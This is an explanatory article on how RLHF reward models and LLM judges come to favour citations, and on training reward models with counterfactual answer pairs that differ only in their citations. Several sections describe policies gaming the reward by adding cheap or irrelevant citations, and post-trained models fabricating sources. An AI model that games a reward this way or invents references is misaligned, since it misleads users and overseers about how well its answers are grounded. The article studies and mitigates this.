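# Training reward models to ignore citations with counterfactual response pairs

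## Reward models, preference pairs and citations

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's response. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people prefer, then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful because people can usually pick the better of two answers even when they could not write down a formula for a good one. However, the reward model learns whatever separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones, and some of those differences may have little to do with quality.

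If the people who compare answers tend to favour the ones with references, a reward model can learn to score answers higher for having references, whether or not those references support the answer. One possible remedy is to train the reward model on citation pairs, which are two copies of the same answer that differ only in their citations because someone has added, removed, swapped or falsified them. Researchers have already tried this kind of training against other surface features, such as length and jargon. Nobody appears to have published a reward model trained on citation pairs alone, so much of the case for the method rests on those experiments.

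### One question, two answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006 to show what RLHF changes in a language model. The same fact can also illustrate citations. The plain answer to "Who was the president of the United States in 2006?" is "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006." The cited answer is the same sentence with "(Encyclopaedia Britannica, 'George W. Bush')" at the end.

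Both answers are correct, and the encyclopaedia entry exists and covers his time in office. The citation gives a doubtful reader somewhere to look, but this adds little for a fact this well known.

### From comparisons to scores

The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt and a label indicating which response is preferred or that they are tied. The labels come from human raters or an LLM judge, a language model prompted to choose between responses or grade them.

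To build the reward model itself, a developer usually takes an existing language model and adds a small final layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. Write r(A) for the number that response A gets. To connect such numbers with choices, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of item i beating item j is i's share of their combined strength, pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to the item's score gives

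P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. A score of 1.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score.

Training then adjusts the model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

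loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the cited answer 1.2 and the plain answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater would choose the cited answer 69% of the time. If the rater chose the cited answer, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the rater chose the plain answer, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be about 0.69 for either choice. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. It is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so a label that the model considered less likely changes the model more.

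This loss doesn't account for why a rater preferred a response. Suppose a hundred raters each compare a plain and a cited version of the same correct answer, and 69 pick the cited one. Some may have looked up the source and been satisfied, while others merely thought the reference looked scholarly, but the data has the same label for both groups. If the two versions don't differ in any other way, the average loss is smallest when the cited version scores 0.8 higher, so training will produce that difference if it can.

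### Why a cheap feature spreads

Once the reward model exists, the developer has the policy respond to many prompts, scores the responses with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Without a constraint, this training would move the policy far from the competent language model it started as. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

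*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this, in which the effect on a single feature is easiest to see. The policy maximises the expected score minus 1/β times the KL divergence, so a larger β means harder optimisation. (Lambert multiplies the penalty by β instead, so a larger β there means weaker optimisation.) The best policy has a closed form. Each response's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

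In the example, a citation adds 0.8 to the score. If the starting model cites a source in 20% of its answers, and cited and plain answers are otherwise alike, then β = 1 multiplies the odds of a citation by e^0.8, or about 2.2. The share of cited answers rises from 20% to about 36%, or to about 73% with β = 3, although the answers are no more accurate than before.

For any feature that a response either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues give the exact change in its share:

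change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the feature's share under the starting model, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β × score) among the responses with and without it, and Z is the same average over all responses. The feature becomes more common whenever m₁ exceeds m₀. If the starting model almost always or almost never cites, p(1 − p) is close to zero, leaving little variation to amplify. As β grows, the averages give more weight to very high scores, so a few cited answers with such scores can make citations more common even where a citation does not raise the typical score.

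Developers can also use the scores without further training. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N candidate answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. If the policy cites a source one time in five and eight candidates are otherwise equal, the chance that at least one has a citation is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, in which case the system returns an answer with a citation. A citation bonus of 0.01 would have the same effect as one of 0.8, but the size of the bonus matters when candidates differ in other ways, as real ones do.

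Shapira and colleagues wrote about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their algebra holds for any bounded feature of a response, including citations, but whether reward models favour citations has to be tested empirically.

A policy can add a citation in a few tokens without changing the answer, whereas finding a source that supports the claim takes work. Lambert calls this sort of outcome over-optimisation and treats it as a persistent risk of RLHF. The score is only a proxy for what users want, and a strong optimiser will raise it in any way available, including ways that bring no benefit in real use. The KL penalty limits how far this goes but does not correct the score.

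### Presence, validity and support

"Has a good citation" runs together three properties. Citation presence is whether, and how often, a response cites anything. Citation validity is whether the cited source exists and the response identifies it correctly. Citation support is whether the source backs the claim that the citation is attached to. Four versions of the Bush answer show how they come apart:

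| What follows the answer | Presence | Validity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | – | – |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica, "George W. Bush" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica, "Photosynthesis" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A book that nobody wrote | Yes | No | No |

Cases like the third row occur in practice. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, describes a model that stated how well an mRNA vaccine protected against symptomatic COVID-19 and attached an identifier from PubMed, the index of medical literature. The identifier led to a real ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. The model's figure was roughly right, and its text named the correct trial. The case is slightly awkward to classify, because the identifier alone is a valid citation without support, but read together with the text, it misidentifies the trial that the model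 meant. Either way, it would have passed a check that the link works. Jeong hypothesizes that such citations may be more hazardous than obvious fabrications, because a reader who follows the link finds a genuine paper and is more inclined to trust the claim.

Many citation checks test only whether the reference exists. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) recommends looking up generated references in bibliographic databases such as Crossref and Semantic Scholar, but notes as a limitation that it did not test whether a verified reference supports the claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) makes the general point that a well-formed citation is not by itself evidence of grounding.

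### What the reward model can see

An ordinary reward model takes the prompt and the response as one string of text and returns a number. It can't search the web or open links, so any judgement it makes about a source has to come from the wording of the citation and what the underlying language model retained from earlier training.

A reward model could in principle learn to penalize a citation whose title doesn't fit the claim, such as a source titled "Photosynthesis" cited for a fact about a president. But a bare identifier, like the one in Jeong's example, gives no such clue, and "(Li et al. 2025a)" gives hardly any. Even a fitting title doesn't guarantee that the source contains the claim. The reward model therefore has complete information about whether a citation is present, but little about whether it is valid or supports the claim.

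LLM judges often cannot check cited sources either. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, study two collections of paired answers to scientific questions. The human annotators could open the cited sources, but the LLM judges could not search for or verify them. Even if every rater checked every source, the reward model would receive only the text and the final choice. If most answers with citations in the data had sources that passed the raters' checks, the presence of citations would predict the raters' choices quite well. The model could then rely on that presence without ever having access to whether the sources were sound, which is what the raters cared about.

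In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a reward model that calls external tools to collect evidence about two long answers before it chooses between them. They built it because judging such answers often takes more information than a standard reward model has stored. Training on citation pairs is aimed at standard reward models, which cannot look things up.

### Counterfactuals and invariance

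A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the preference labels in the training data without making a response better. Deciding whether a feature makes a response better involves judgement. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally describes a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks should not matter, and analysts can disagree. Citations are a harder case than most because people include them for good reasons. Hou and colleagues note that they help to guard against invented claims and let readers check what they are told. Citations serve these purposes when they support the claims they accompany. Their mere presence may be a spurious cue, because a response can include citations that don't support its claims, and adding them takes almost no effort.

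Comparing the average scores of cited and uncited answers isn't enough to show whether a reward model depends on the presence of citations, because answers with citations may also be longer, more technical or more careful, and those differences could affect the scores too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about other surface features and uses counterfactual pairs instead. A counterfactual response is the original response with one feature changed and everything else kept the same. The plain answer is the counterfactual of the cited one, and because the sentence about Bush is identical in both, any difference between their scores must come from the citation.

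Invariance means that the score stays the same when only the spurious cue changes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all cue values z and z′, where T(z) is the prompt and response as they would be if the cue had the value z. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) requires the same invariance to features such as length and style. In practice, a trained network will meet the condition only approximately.

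In the Bush example, the aim is to reduce the 0.8 gap to zero. The reward model would then predict an even split between the plain and cited answers, and optimising the policy would leave its citation rate at 20%, again assuming the answers differ in nothing else. Changing the reference from "George W. Bush" to "Photosynthesis" should not raise the score either.

A model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly invariant to citations but useless, so the training also has to preserve the differences that matter. An answer that names Bill Clinton must still score lower, with or without a reference. If the reward model ignores citations altogether, a reference that supports the claim, like the one in the second row of the table, adds no more to the score than one that does not. Any credit for support then has to come from a component that can open the source.

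## Evidence that raters and judges respond to citations

If a reward model favours citations, the bias probably starts with the human raters and LLM judges who label its training data. In one large study, members of the public comparing AI search tools tended to choose answers with more citations, but in another large study, researchers comparing answers to scientific questions tended to choose answers with fewer.

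### Public votes on AI search tools

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website over seven weeks. Each visitor asked a question, read answers from two anonymous language models that could search the web, then chose one answer, declared a tie or rejected both. The answers contained clickable citations. The site had 11,650 users in 136 countries, and their questions ranged from simple facts to product recommendations and market analysis.

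To relate the votes to the citations, Miroyan and colleagues added a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A over B = s(A) − s(B) + βx

Here s(A) and s(B) are the overall strengths of the language models that wrote the two answers, and x is the normalized difference between the answers in some feature. The votes determine β. If β is positive, voters tended to choose the answer with more of the feature when the models were equally strong.

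For the number of citations, β was 0.209. If two models are equally strong and x is 1, the answer with more citations wins about 55% of the time. For length, β was 0.334, which gives about 58%. The preference for citations was strongest when users asked for an analysis, and was not statistically significant when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging.

Miroyan and colleagues then examined whether it mattered if the citations supported the claims. They sampled about 800 conversations, downloaded the cited pages and had an LLM label each claim-citation pair as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Human experts checked some of the labels. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and the number of irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. Each coefficient corresponds to a win rate of about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

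Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The numbers fit that conclusion, but they come from a small part of the data and depend on an LLM's labels. When the researchers inspected the "irrelevant" citations, they found invented connections, but also loosely related sources and claims that went slightly beyond what the source contained. A voter could reasonably find some of those citations useful. It is also unclear from the votes whether voters checked the sources and didn't mind the mismatch, or never opened the links.

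The type of source also mattered slightly. With the number of citations held constant, the coefficient was 0.073 for citing technology sites such as Stack Overflow and −0.071 for citing Wikipedia. After reading some of the rejected answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too static for current events. A reward model trained on these votes could therefore learn to favour certain source names as well as citations in general.

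The same researchers also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without web search, in two arenas, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of citations. In the search arena, where answers carried citations, models with search beat the version without it by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. In a general chat arena, the researchers hid the search version's inline citations so that they would not bias the votes, and it lost to the version without search by 156 votes to 143, with 245 ties. The two arenas also had different questions and opponents, and users of the search arena expected answers based on the web.

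### Researchers' votes on scientific answers

Hou and colleagues found a different pattern in two collections of votes by researchers. SciArena has votes from 102 researchers on answers to scientific questions. In 12,249 of its comparisons, both answers had at least one citation and the vote was not a tie, as the study required. ResearchQA had only 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two language models, with votes from a pool of 31 annotators with PhDs.

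The analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity. Diversity is the Shannon entropy of the cited sources, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Citing four papers once each gives an answer four citations and a diversity of 2. Citing the same four papers twice each gives it eight citations, but the diversity is still 2. Citing eight papers once each gives it eight citations and a diversity of 3.

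Hou and colleagues analyzed both measures with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates overall trends while allowing for differences between groups. In SciArena, the groups included the language models, subject areas and question types. The regression also controlled for each answer's length and for how much of its content was missing from the other answer. They report each result as the change in an answer's chance of being chosen when a measure rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data.

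In SciArena, the researchers were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose an answer whose citations were one standard deviation more diverse, and 3.5 points less likely to choose one with more citations. In ResearchQA, the corresponding differences were 11.7 points up and 6.5 points down. The directions agree, but two of the four 95% confidence intervals only just exclude zero. The interval for diversity in SciArena starts at 0.06, and the interval for the number of citations in ResearchQA ends at −0.05.

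Hou and colleagues also gave the same pairs to four LLM judges, showing each pair in both orders to allow for any preference for the first or second answer. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general-purpose models, while Skywork's developers trained it specifically to judge answers. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with an asterisk where the estimate differs significantly from zero.

| Judge | SciArena: diversity | SciArena: number | ResearchQA: diversity | ResearchQA: number |
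|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.78* | −3.55* | +11.65* | −6.47* |
| Llama | +7.47* | −2.07* | +7.76* | +0.67 |
| Gemma | +5.15* | +1.41 | +8.82* | +1.53 |
| Qwen | +6.18* | −0.44 | +4.35 | −0.66 |
| Skywork | +7.04* | −12.82* | +0.34 | −2.25 |

All four judges favoured diverse citations in SciArena more strongly than the researchers did. The judges differed on the number of citations. Skywork's preference for fewer was more than three times as strong as the researchers', while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference. But neither of Skywork's preferences was significant in ResearchQA, where 169 comparisons are too few to rule out a moderate one.

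The judges' instructions may have contributed to these results, because they listed "appropriate use of citations" as a criterion, along with relevance, accuracy and clarity. Hou and colleagues tried two variants of the prompt, one with a request for step-by-step reasoning and the other with a warning against being influenced by length. The judges made the same choice at least 84% of the time. Both variants kept the citation criterion, so the effect of removing it is unknown.

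ResearchQA provides another comparison between people and LLM judges. Its answers usually have numbered citations and a reference list at the end, but sometimes a number in the text has no entry in the list, or an entry has no number in the text. When an answer had one standard deviation more of these mismatches, the researchers were about 10 points less likely to choose it. The mismatches had no significant effect on the choices of any of the four LLM judges. A judge can notice these mismatches without access to the sources, so the lack of search tools can't explain the difference.

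### Why the two studies may disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured citations. Miroyan and colleagues describe their measure as the number of cited sources, and they did not measure repetition separately. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of the number of citations with diversity held constant, so extra citations are largely repeated references to sources the answer already cites, as in the example with four papers cited twice each. The researchers' preference for fewer citations may therefore be mainly a dislike of repetition. Whether they would prefer eight different papers to four is harder to tell from the regression, because the answer with eight is higher on both measures and the two measures have opposite effects.

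The controls also differ. Hou and colleagues estimated the effects of length, content and citations together. Miroyan and colleagues appear to have estimated the coefficients for length and number of citations separately and combined them only when adjusting the models' rankings. Longer answers usually have room for more citations, so some of the 0.209 coefficient for citations may reflect a preference for length.

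The comparisons also differed in how the models found their sources. In SciArena, both models in a pair received the same retrieved documents, so a difference in citations mostly reflected how each model wrote its answer. In the public votes, the models used different search systems and settings. Perplexity's sonar-pro won 63.9% of its comparisons when it could put more search results into its answer and 57.6% with a medium amount. The larger setting also produced more citations and longer answers. Voters may have preferred those answers because they contained more information, rather than because they had more citations. Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and coverage may be correlated with the number of citations, and leave that analysis to future work.

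The people and their tasks also differed. Visitors to the public site asked whatever they liked and could vote at any time, and many may have used citations as a quick sign that the model had looked something up. A researcher judging an answer in a familiar field has other ways to assess it, will recognize some of the sources, and may see five references after a vague sentence as padding.

The interface could also matter. The public site displayed links that readers could click or skip, whereas SciArena put authors' names and years in the sentence, as in "(Li et al. 2025a)", sometimes with four references in a row. Hou and colleagues note that citations can add to a reader's mental effort, and SciArena's format seems more likely to do so. But Miroyan and colleagues randomly varied whether answers used a standard citation style or the provider's own, and found no significant effect on votes.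 Their two styles may have differed less than a small link and a line of names do.

People might also like citations up to a point and dislike them after that. Both regressions assume that every additional unit has the same effect, so neither could detect this. Answers on the public site averaged 5.7 citations for factual questions and 6.9 for recommendations. If scientific answers had many more, the two groups of voters could have similar tastes and still produce coefficients with opposite signs. Testing any of these explanations would require showing the same answers to both groups or varying one condition at a time.

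All of these results are correlations, as both teams state. An answer with more citations differs from its competitor in many other ways, and the regressions can only adjust for the differences the researchers measured. But Hou and colleagues point out that an LLM judge can learn to rely on a feature even if that feature doesn't cause the preference, and the same applies to a reward model.

### Changing only the references

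Changing only the references in an answer can establish whether they affect a judge's decision. Two studies from 2024 did this with fake references. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) compared the choices of human and LLM judges with and without fake references added to the answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2024) included fake citations in a broader set of tests for biases in LLM judges. Both papers call the effect authority bias, a tendency to trust a statement more because it appears to have an authority behind it. Fake references changed some of the judges' decisions, and some judges were more susceptible than others. The LLMs tested are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence that the problem can occur than of how large it is today.

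Hou and colleagues took the opposite approach and damaged references that were already there. For each question in ResearchQA, they picked one of the two answers at random and edited its reference list, leaving the text and the numbered markers as they were. They then measured how much less often the four LLM judges chose that answer. There were four kinds of edit:

- changing every publication year to a year in the future;
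- changing every year to a random, incorrect year in the past;
- shuffling the words in each title;
- exchanging the web addresses among the references, so that titles no longer matched their links.

Each of the first three edits reduced every judge's preference for the edited answer, by between 5.9 and 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses reduced it by 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant only for Gemma and Skywork. That test used 126 of the 169 questions, because swapping addresses requires an answer with at least two references.

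Even when a judge had originally preferred an answer in both presentation orders, the edits could change its choice. Shuffling the titles made the judge switch to the other answer in at least one order for 36% to 46% of these questions, depending on the judge, and using incorrect past years did so for 37% to 67%. Only the reference list had changed, so the edits must have caused the drops. They are therefore stronger evidence that LLM judges respond to citations than the regressions are.

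The judges penalized bad references, but they could have done so without knowing anything about the sources, because the titles were shuffled. "Networks for neural translation machine attention" is visibly wrong whether or not a paper with those words in a sensible order exists. A judge that only proofread the list would penalize it, and so would a judge that looked up every paper, so the result is consistent with either kind of judge.

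Two kinds of edit suggest that the judges did little checking. Swapping the web addresses between citations left each title and address looking normal, but most of the links then led to the wrong paper. Someone who followed the links would notice at once, yet the judges hardly reacted. The other kind of edit changed the dates. A judge that compared each year with the paper's actual publication date should penalize a future year at least as much as an incorrect past one, because a paper can't come from the future. But for all four judges, incorrect past years caused larger drops, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. Hou and colleagues do not explain this pattern. Perhaps a paper dated a few years ahead looks recent to a model whose training data ended some time ago, while a random past year makes a source look outdated. They conclude that the edits show the judges are sensitive to changes in citations, but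 leave open how far the judges' preferences depend on validity.

A test of validity would need false references that look normal, such as a plausible title and authors in a real journal for a paper that doesn't exist. None of the four edits produces such a reference. The edits also don't test support, because they never replace a source with a real but unrelated one. Nor do they include a harmless change, such as a different citation style, to show how much of each drop comes from the list looking different. Edits of this kind could still help test a trained reward model, though a lower score wouldn't prove that the model checks sources.

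### What a simple scoring rule would reward

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) built a scoring rule based only on superficial features of citations and examined which answers it scored higher. Naboulsi, the preprint's sole author, publicly registered his hypotheses and methods before querying any model. He compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions of the same models after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

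The scoring rule was a small preference model with four inputs: the number of citations, how closely they followed a standard format, how plausible the authors' names looked, and how plausible the publication venues looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. Naboulsi trained it on answers from Tülu 3 models and tested it on 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo 2 models. Each pair contained a base model's and a post-trained model's answer to the same question. The preference model scored the post-trained answer higher in 86% of the pairs.

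Almost all of that preference came from the number of citations. The OLMo 2 base model averaged 0.09 citations per answer, and the final post-trained model averaged 1.31. When Naboulsi kept only the pairs whose answers differed by at most one citation, the preference fell to 79%. He had registered this check in advance, but it still included pairs in which one answer had no citations and the other had one, the most common difference in the data. He then added a stricter check, keeping only the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations. The preference model tied on 856 of these, chose the post-trained answer in 38, and chose the base answer in 10. Counting each tie as half a win gives a 51.6% preference for the post-trained model.

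This result shows that a rule with access to the number of citations can favour one kind of model without using names or formatting. It doesn't show that human raters or commercial reward models do the same. The test was also unlikely to detect an effect of plausible-looking details, because most of the pairs with equal numbers probably had no citations. Naboulsi claims only that the rule rewards quantity, not that it rewards fabricated scholarly detail.

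A separate experiment in the same study looked at what kind of citations such a rule would reward. Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve models under four prompts, one of which asked for at least two academic citations. Among post-trained models, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 34% under a neutral prompt to 74% under the citation prompt. Because longer answers have room for more citations, another prompt asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. The citation prompt produced 28 percentage points more fabrication than this one, so length alone can't account for the increase.

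Some of the increase arises because Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if even one of its citations was, which gave answers with more citations more chances to qualify. In his later analysis of fifteen models, asking for citations raised the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. This ratio fell to 2.28 when he adjusted for the number of citations. The number of citations thus accounts for much of the effect, and the simple scoring rule also gave higher scores to answers with more citations.

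A weakness of these measurements is that only one person, Naboulsi, checked by hand whether citations were fabricated. He first classified them by searching bibliographic databases and then using an LLM with web access. Of 60 sampled citations that the LLM had called fabricated, he agreed on 48. Of 20 that the databases had confirmed as real, he judged 8 to be fabricated. He then had the LLM re-examine most of the database-confirmed citations, and he reports the results with and without this correction. The gap between the request for citations and the length-matched prompt is 28 points with the correction and 13 without it. The direction is the same in both versions, but we can't know how often a second annotator would have disagreed with his labels.

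Naboulsi answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven". He observed models at different stages of training but never changed the reward, so he can't conclude that a reward for citations caused the fabrication. Models that have learned to follow instructions may instead invent sources because a prompt asks for them and they have none. Proving the cause would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

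His data on the stages of training are also consistent with both explanations. Most of the rise in fabrication had already occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and no reward model is involved. But the number of citations per answer in OLMo 2 rose from 0.09 to 0.76 with supervised fine-tuning, and then to 1.33 with direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. One would expect the second rise if the preference pairs favoured answers with citations, but also if they favoured thorough or obedient answers, which happen to cite more.

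### Measuring the bias before correcting it

A developer who assumed that raters always like citations might subtract a little from the score for each one. With votes like those from the public search site, this would push the reward model in the right direction. With labels from Skywork on SciArena, it would make an existing bias worse, because that judge already marks answers down heavily for having more citations. With labels from Gemma or Qwen, it might introduce a bias where there was none. The developer therefore has to measure the size and direction of the bias in each dataset, and again after changing the judge that labels it.

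A single coefficient for the number of citations isn't enough for this purpose. Raters may respond differently to a new source and to another mention of an old one, as the researchers in SciArena seem to have done, and a regression that merges the two could show no effect when there are two opposite ones. The step from no citations to one needs particular attention because it is the difference between the two Bush answers and the easiest change for a policy to make. Neither study reveals much about that step, because Hou and colleagues excluded every SciArena pair in which either answer had no citations, and the answers on the public site usually had several.

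A developer can start with a regression on the labels, but it still has the problem that cited answers differ from uncited ones in other ways. A more direct approach, proposed here and not tried in any of these studies, is to train a reward model on the labels as usual and then compare its scores for copies of the same answer with different citations. If adding a reference raises the score by 0.8 on average, as in the Bush example, the correction has to remove that increase. If the average is close to zero, the individual pairs are still worth checking, because a bonus on some questions and a penalty on others can cancel out.

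## Constructing pairs that differ only in their citations

Making two copies of an answer that differ only in their citations takes some care. Adding a citation makes an answer longer, removing one may leave a sentence that doesn't make sense, and a language model that inserts one often changes other wording as well. A reward model trained on such pairs would also learn from those differences. The procedure described here is a proposal that draws on studies that edited answers to test LLM judges or measure reward models.

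### The four operators

A citation operator is an edit that adds, removes, swaps or falsifies a citation. The table shows each edit applied to the end of the answer "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006."

| Operator | Before | After | Presence | Validity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Nothing | Encyclopaedia Britannica, "George W. Bush" | No → yes | – → yes | – → yes |
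| Remove | Encyclopaedia Britannica, "George W. Bush" | Nothing | Yes → no | Yes → – | Yes → – |
| Swap | Encyclopaedia Britannica, "George W. Bush" | Encyclopaedia Britannica, "Photosynthesis" | Same | Same | Yes → no |
| Falsify | Encyclopaedia Britannica, "George W. Bush" | A book that nobody wrote | Same | Yes → no | Yes → no |

An added citation doesn't have to support the answer. If the developer adds the entry on photosynthesis to the plain answer, the answer now has a citation but no additional support. The developer should record whether the added source supports the answer, because that affects which label the pair should get.

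Falsifying can also mean changing a detail of a real source, such as crediting the Britannica entry to the wrong author. The citation is then inaccurate, but a reader could still find the entry, which would still support the claim. However, a small change can produce a swap if it points to another real source. For example, changing the title to "George H. W. Bush" would cite a real entry about the president's father.

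*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) provides an early prompt for inventing whole sources. The prompt has a language model make up a book for a given sentence, with a random surname and initial, a random year between 1990 and 2024, a title containing the sentence's keywords, and a random page number. The results look more normal than the shuffled titles that Hou and colleagues used, but they all have the same form. If the genuine citations in the data are mostly links and journal articles, the reward model could learn to recognize books with page numbers instead of learning whether a citation is valid. Real and invented references should therefore come in the same mix of formats.

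### From an answer to a pair

The developer first selects responses both with and without citations, because adding citations requires answers that have none, while the other three operators require answers that already have them. The collection should leave out questions where the source is part of the answer, such as a request for three papers on sleep, because a response without the papers would be useless to the person asking.

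A less obvious case comes from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether LLM judges prefer wrong answers that appeal to authorities. The researchers told a language model to add fabricated citations to the wrong answers. But one question asks what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed, and the wrong answer cites that 1998 paper, which is real, although the journal later retracted it. Because the question is about the paper, removing or replacing the citation would change what the answer says.

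The next step is to locate the citations and the text that depends on them. Links, bracketed numbers and names with years are easy to find. Dependent text is harder to find. It includes phrases such as "the study found" or "the same authors also report", reference list entries, and the numbering of later citations. If an edit deletes a marker but leaves its entry in the list, the two copies also differ in neatness. The researchers who compared answers in ResearchQA tended to reject answers with such mismatches, so the difference could affect the labels or scores.

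The developer then makes the edit and checks that the claims are unchanged. For most edits, the check only requires deleting the citations from both copies and comparing what is left. If the two texts are identical, the edit can't have altered a claim in the prose. If they differ, a person or a language model has to list the claims in each copy and compare the lists. Someone also has to confirm that a supporting source contains the claim, that a swapped-in source doesn't, and that an invented book doesn't exist.

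The last step is to discard pairs that fail a check. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit answers by rule to study other surface features. They reject a copy if it is empty, identical to the original or shares too few words with it. In maths and code, they also reject it if a number is missing. For citation pairs, the word-overlap and missing-number checks would have to ignore the citations. Otherwise they would reject nearly every copy made by removing a reference with a year in it.

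The developer should also check which pairs the filter discards. If it rejects most answers that name a source in the middle of a sentence, the reward model will train almost entirely on citations in brackets and may behave differently with sources named mid-sentence. All copies of an answer should go into the same split of the data, so that the model isn't tested on an answer used in training.

### Editing by rule or by language model

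A rule can delete "[3]" or "(Li et al. 2025a)" and leave every other character unchanged. This takes little compute, anyone can repeat it, and its mistakes are easy to find because they follow a pattern. But a rule fails on "Li and colleagues show that larger models do better", where deleting the names breaks the sentence. It also can't identify which sentence in an uncited answer would plausibly have a reference, or what the reference should be.

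A language model can add or remove citations, but it tends to change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rewrite texts so that only one feature changed, such as sentiment or length. The model nearly always corrected typos as well, and when the text was a question, it often answered the question instead of rewriting it. Some texts also had no clear value for the feature being changed. After two rewrites for sentiment, a neutral question about whether someone wanted to fold clothes to the same size became a question about folding them so that they were "annoyingly the same size". Something similar could happen if a developer asked for a citation on a sentence that makes no factual claim, such as a greeting or a piece of advice.

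In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a study of biases in LLM judges, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose where to put a plausible academic citation but kept the original prose identical, character for character. A developer could enforce this by having the model return only a position and a reference, and having a program insert the reference. The model then cannot improve the rest of the answer.

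For two other biases, Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the prose. Six graduate students compared 500 rewritten answers with the originals for factual consistency, coherence, completeness and overall quality, and the study found no significant loss of quality. Xu and colleagues left the citation edits out of this check because the prose had not changed. Citation edits used in training pairs would still need checking, since an added reference can make no sense where it is placed even if the sentence is unchanged.

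Yin and colleagues used a smaller check: they read 50 random examples for each of three biases and judged that the edits sounded natural and kept the facts. Even with no failures among 50, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%, or 30 faulty pairs in a set of 500. A few random faults probably do little harm in training, but a fault that always occurs on the same side of the pair is a bigger problem because the model can learn it.

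### Why additions and removals should balance

Adding a citation to a response and removing one can leave traces of editing in different copies. An added citation may sit awkwardly in its sentence in the cited copy, while a removed citation may leave a gap in the uncited copy.

Suppose the citation adds c to the score and the traces of editing add t. Usually t is negative, because edited text tends to be a little clumsy. The cited copy scores c + t higher than the plain one if the pair was made by adding the citation, and c − t higher if it was made by removing it.

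Suppose training pushes these gaps towards zero. With additions alone, the gaps can reach zero with c = 0.3 and t = −0.3. The model would then look unbiased on every training pair, but citations that a policy writes itself have no traces of editing, so they would still earn 0.3. With both kinds of pair, c + t and c − t must both be zero, so c and t must each be zero.

Having equal numbers matters when t can't reach zero. Clumsy text may deserve a lower score, and other training data may keep teaching the model so. If the label says that the copies tie, the loss rises roughly with the square of the gap when the gap is small, and the value of c that minimizes the total is

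c = −t × (additions − removals) / (additions + removals).

If t stays at −0.3 and there are three additions for every removal, the model keeps a citation bonus of 0.15. With equal numbers of additions and removals, the bonus is zero.

This calculation assumes that adding a citation leaves the same kind of trace as removing one. If the reward model can tell an awkward insertion from a gap, it can treat the two differently, and balancing their numbers no longer guarantees anything, so the edits still need to be clean.

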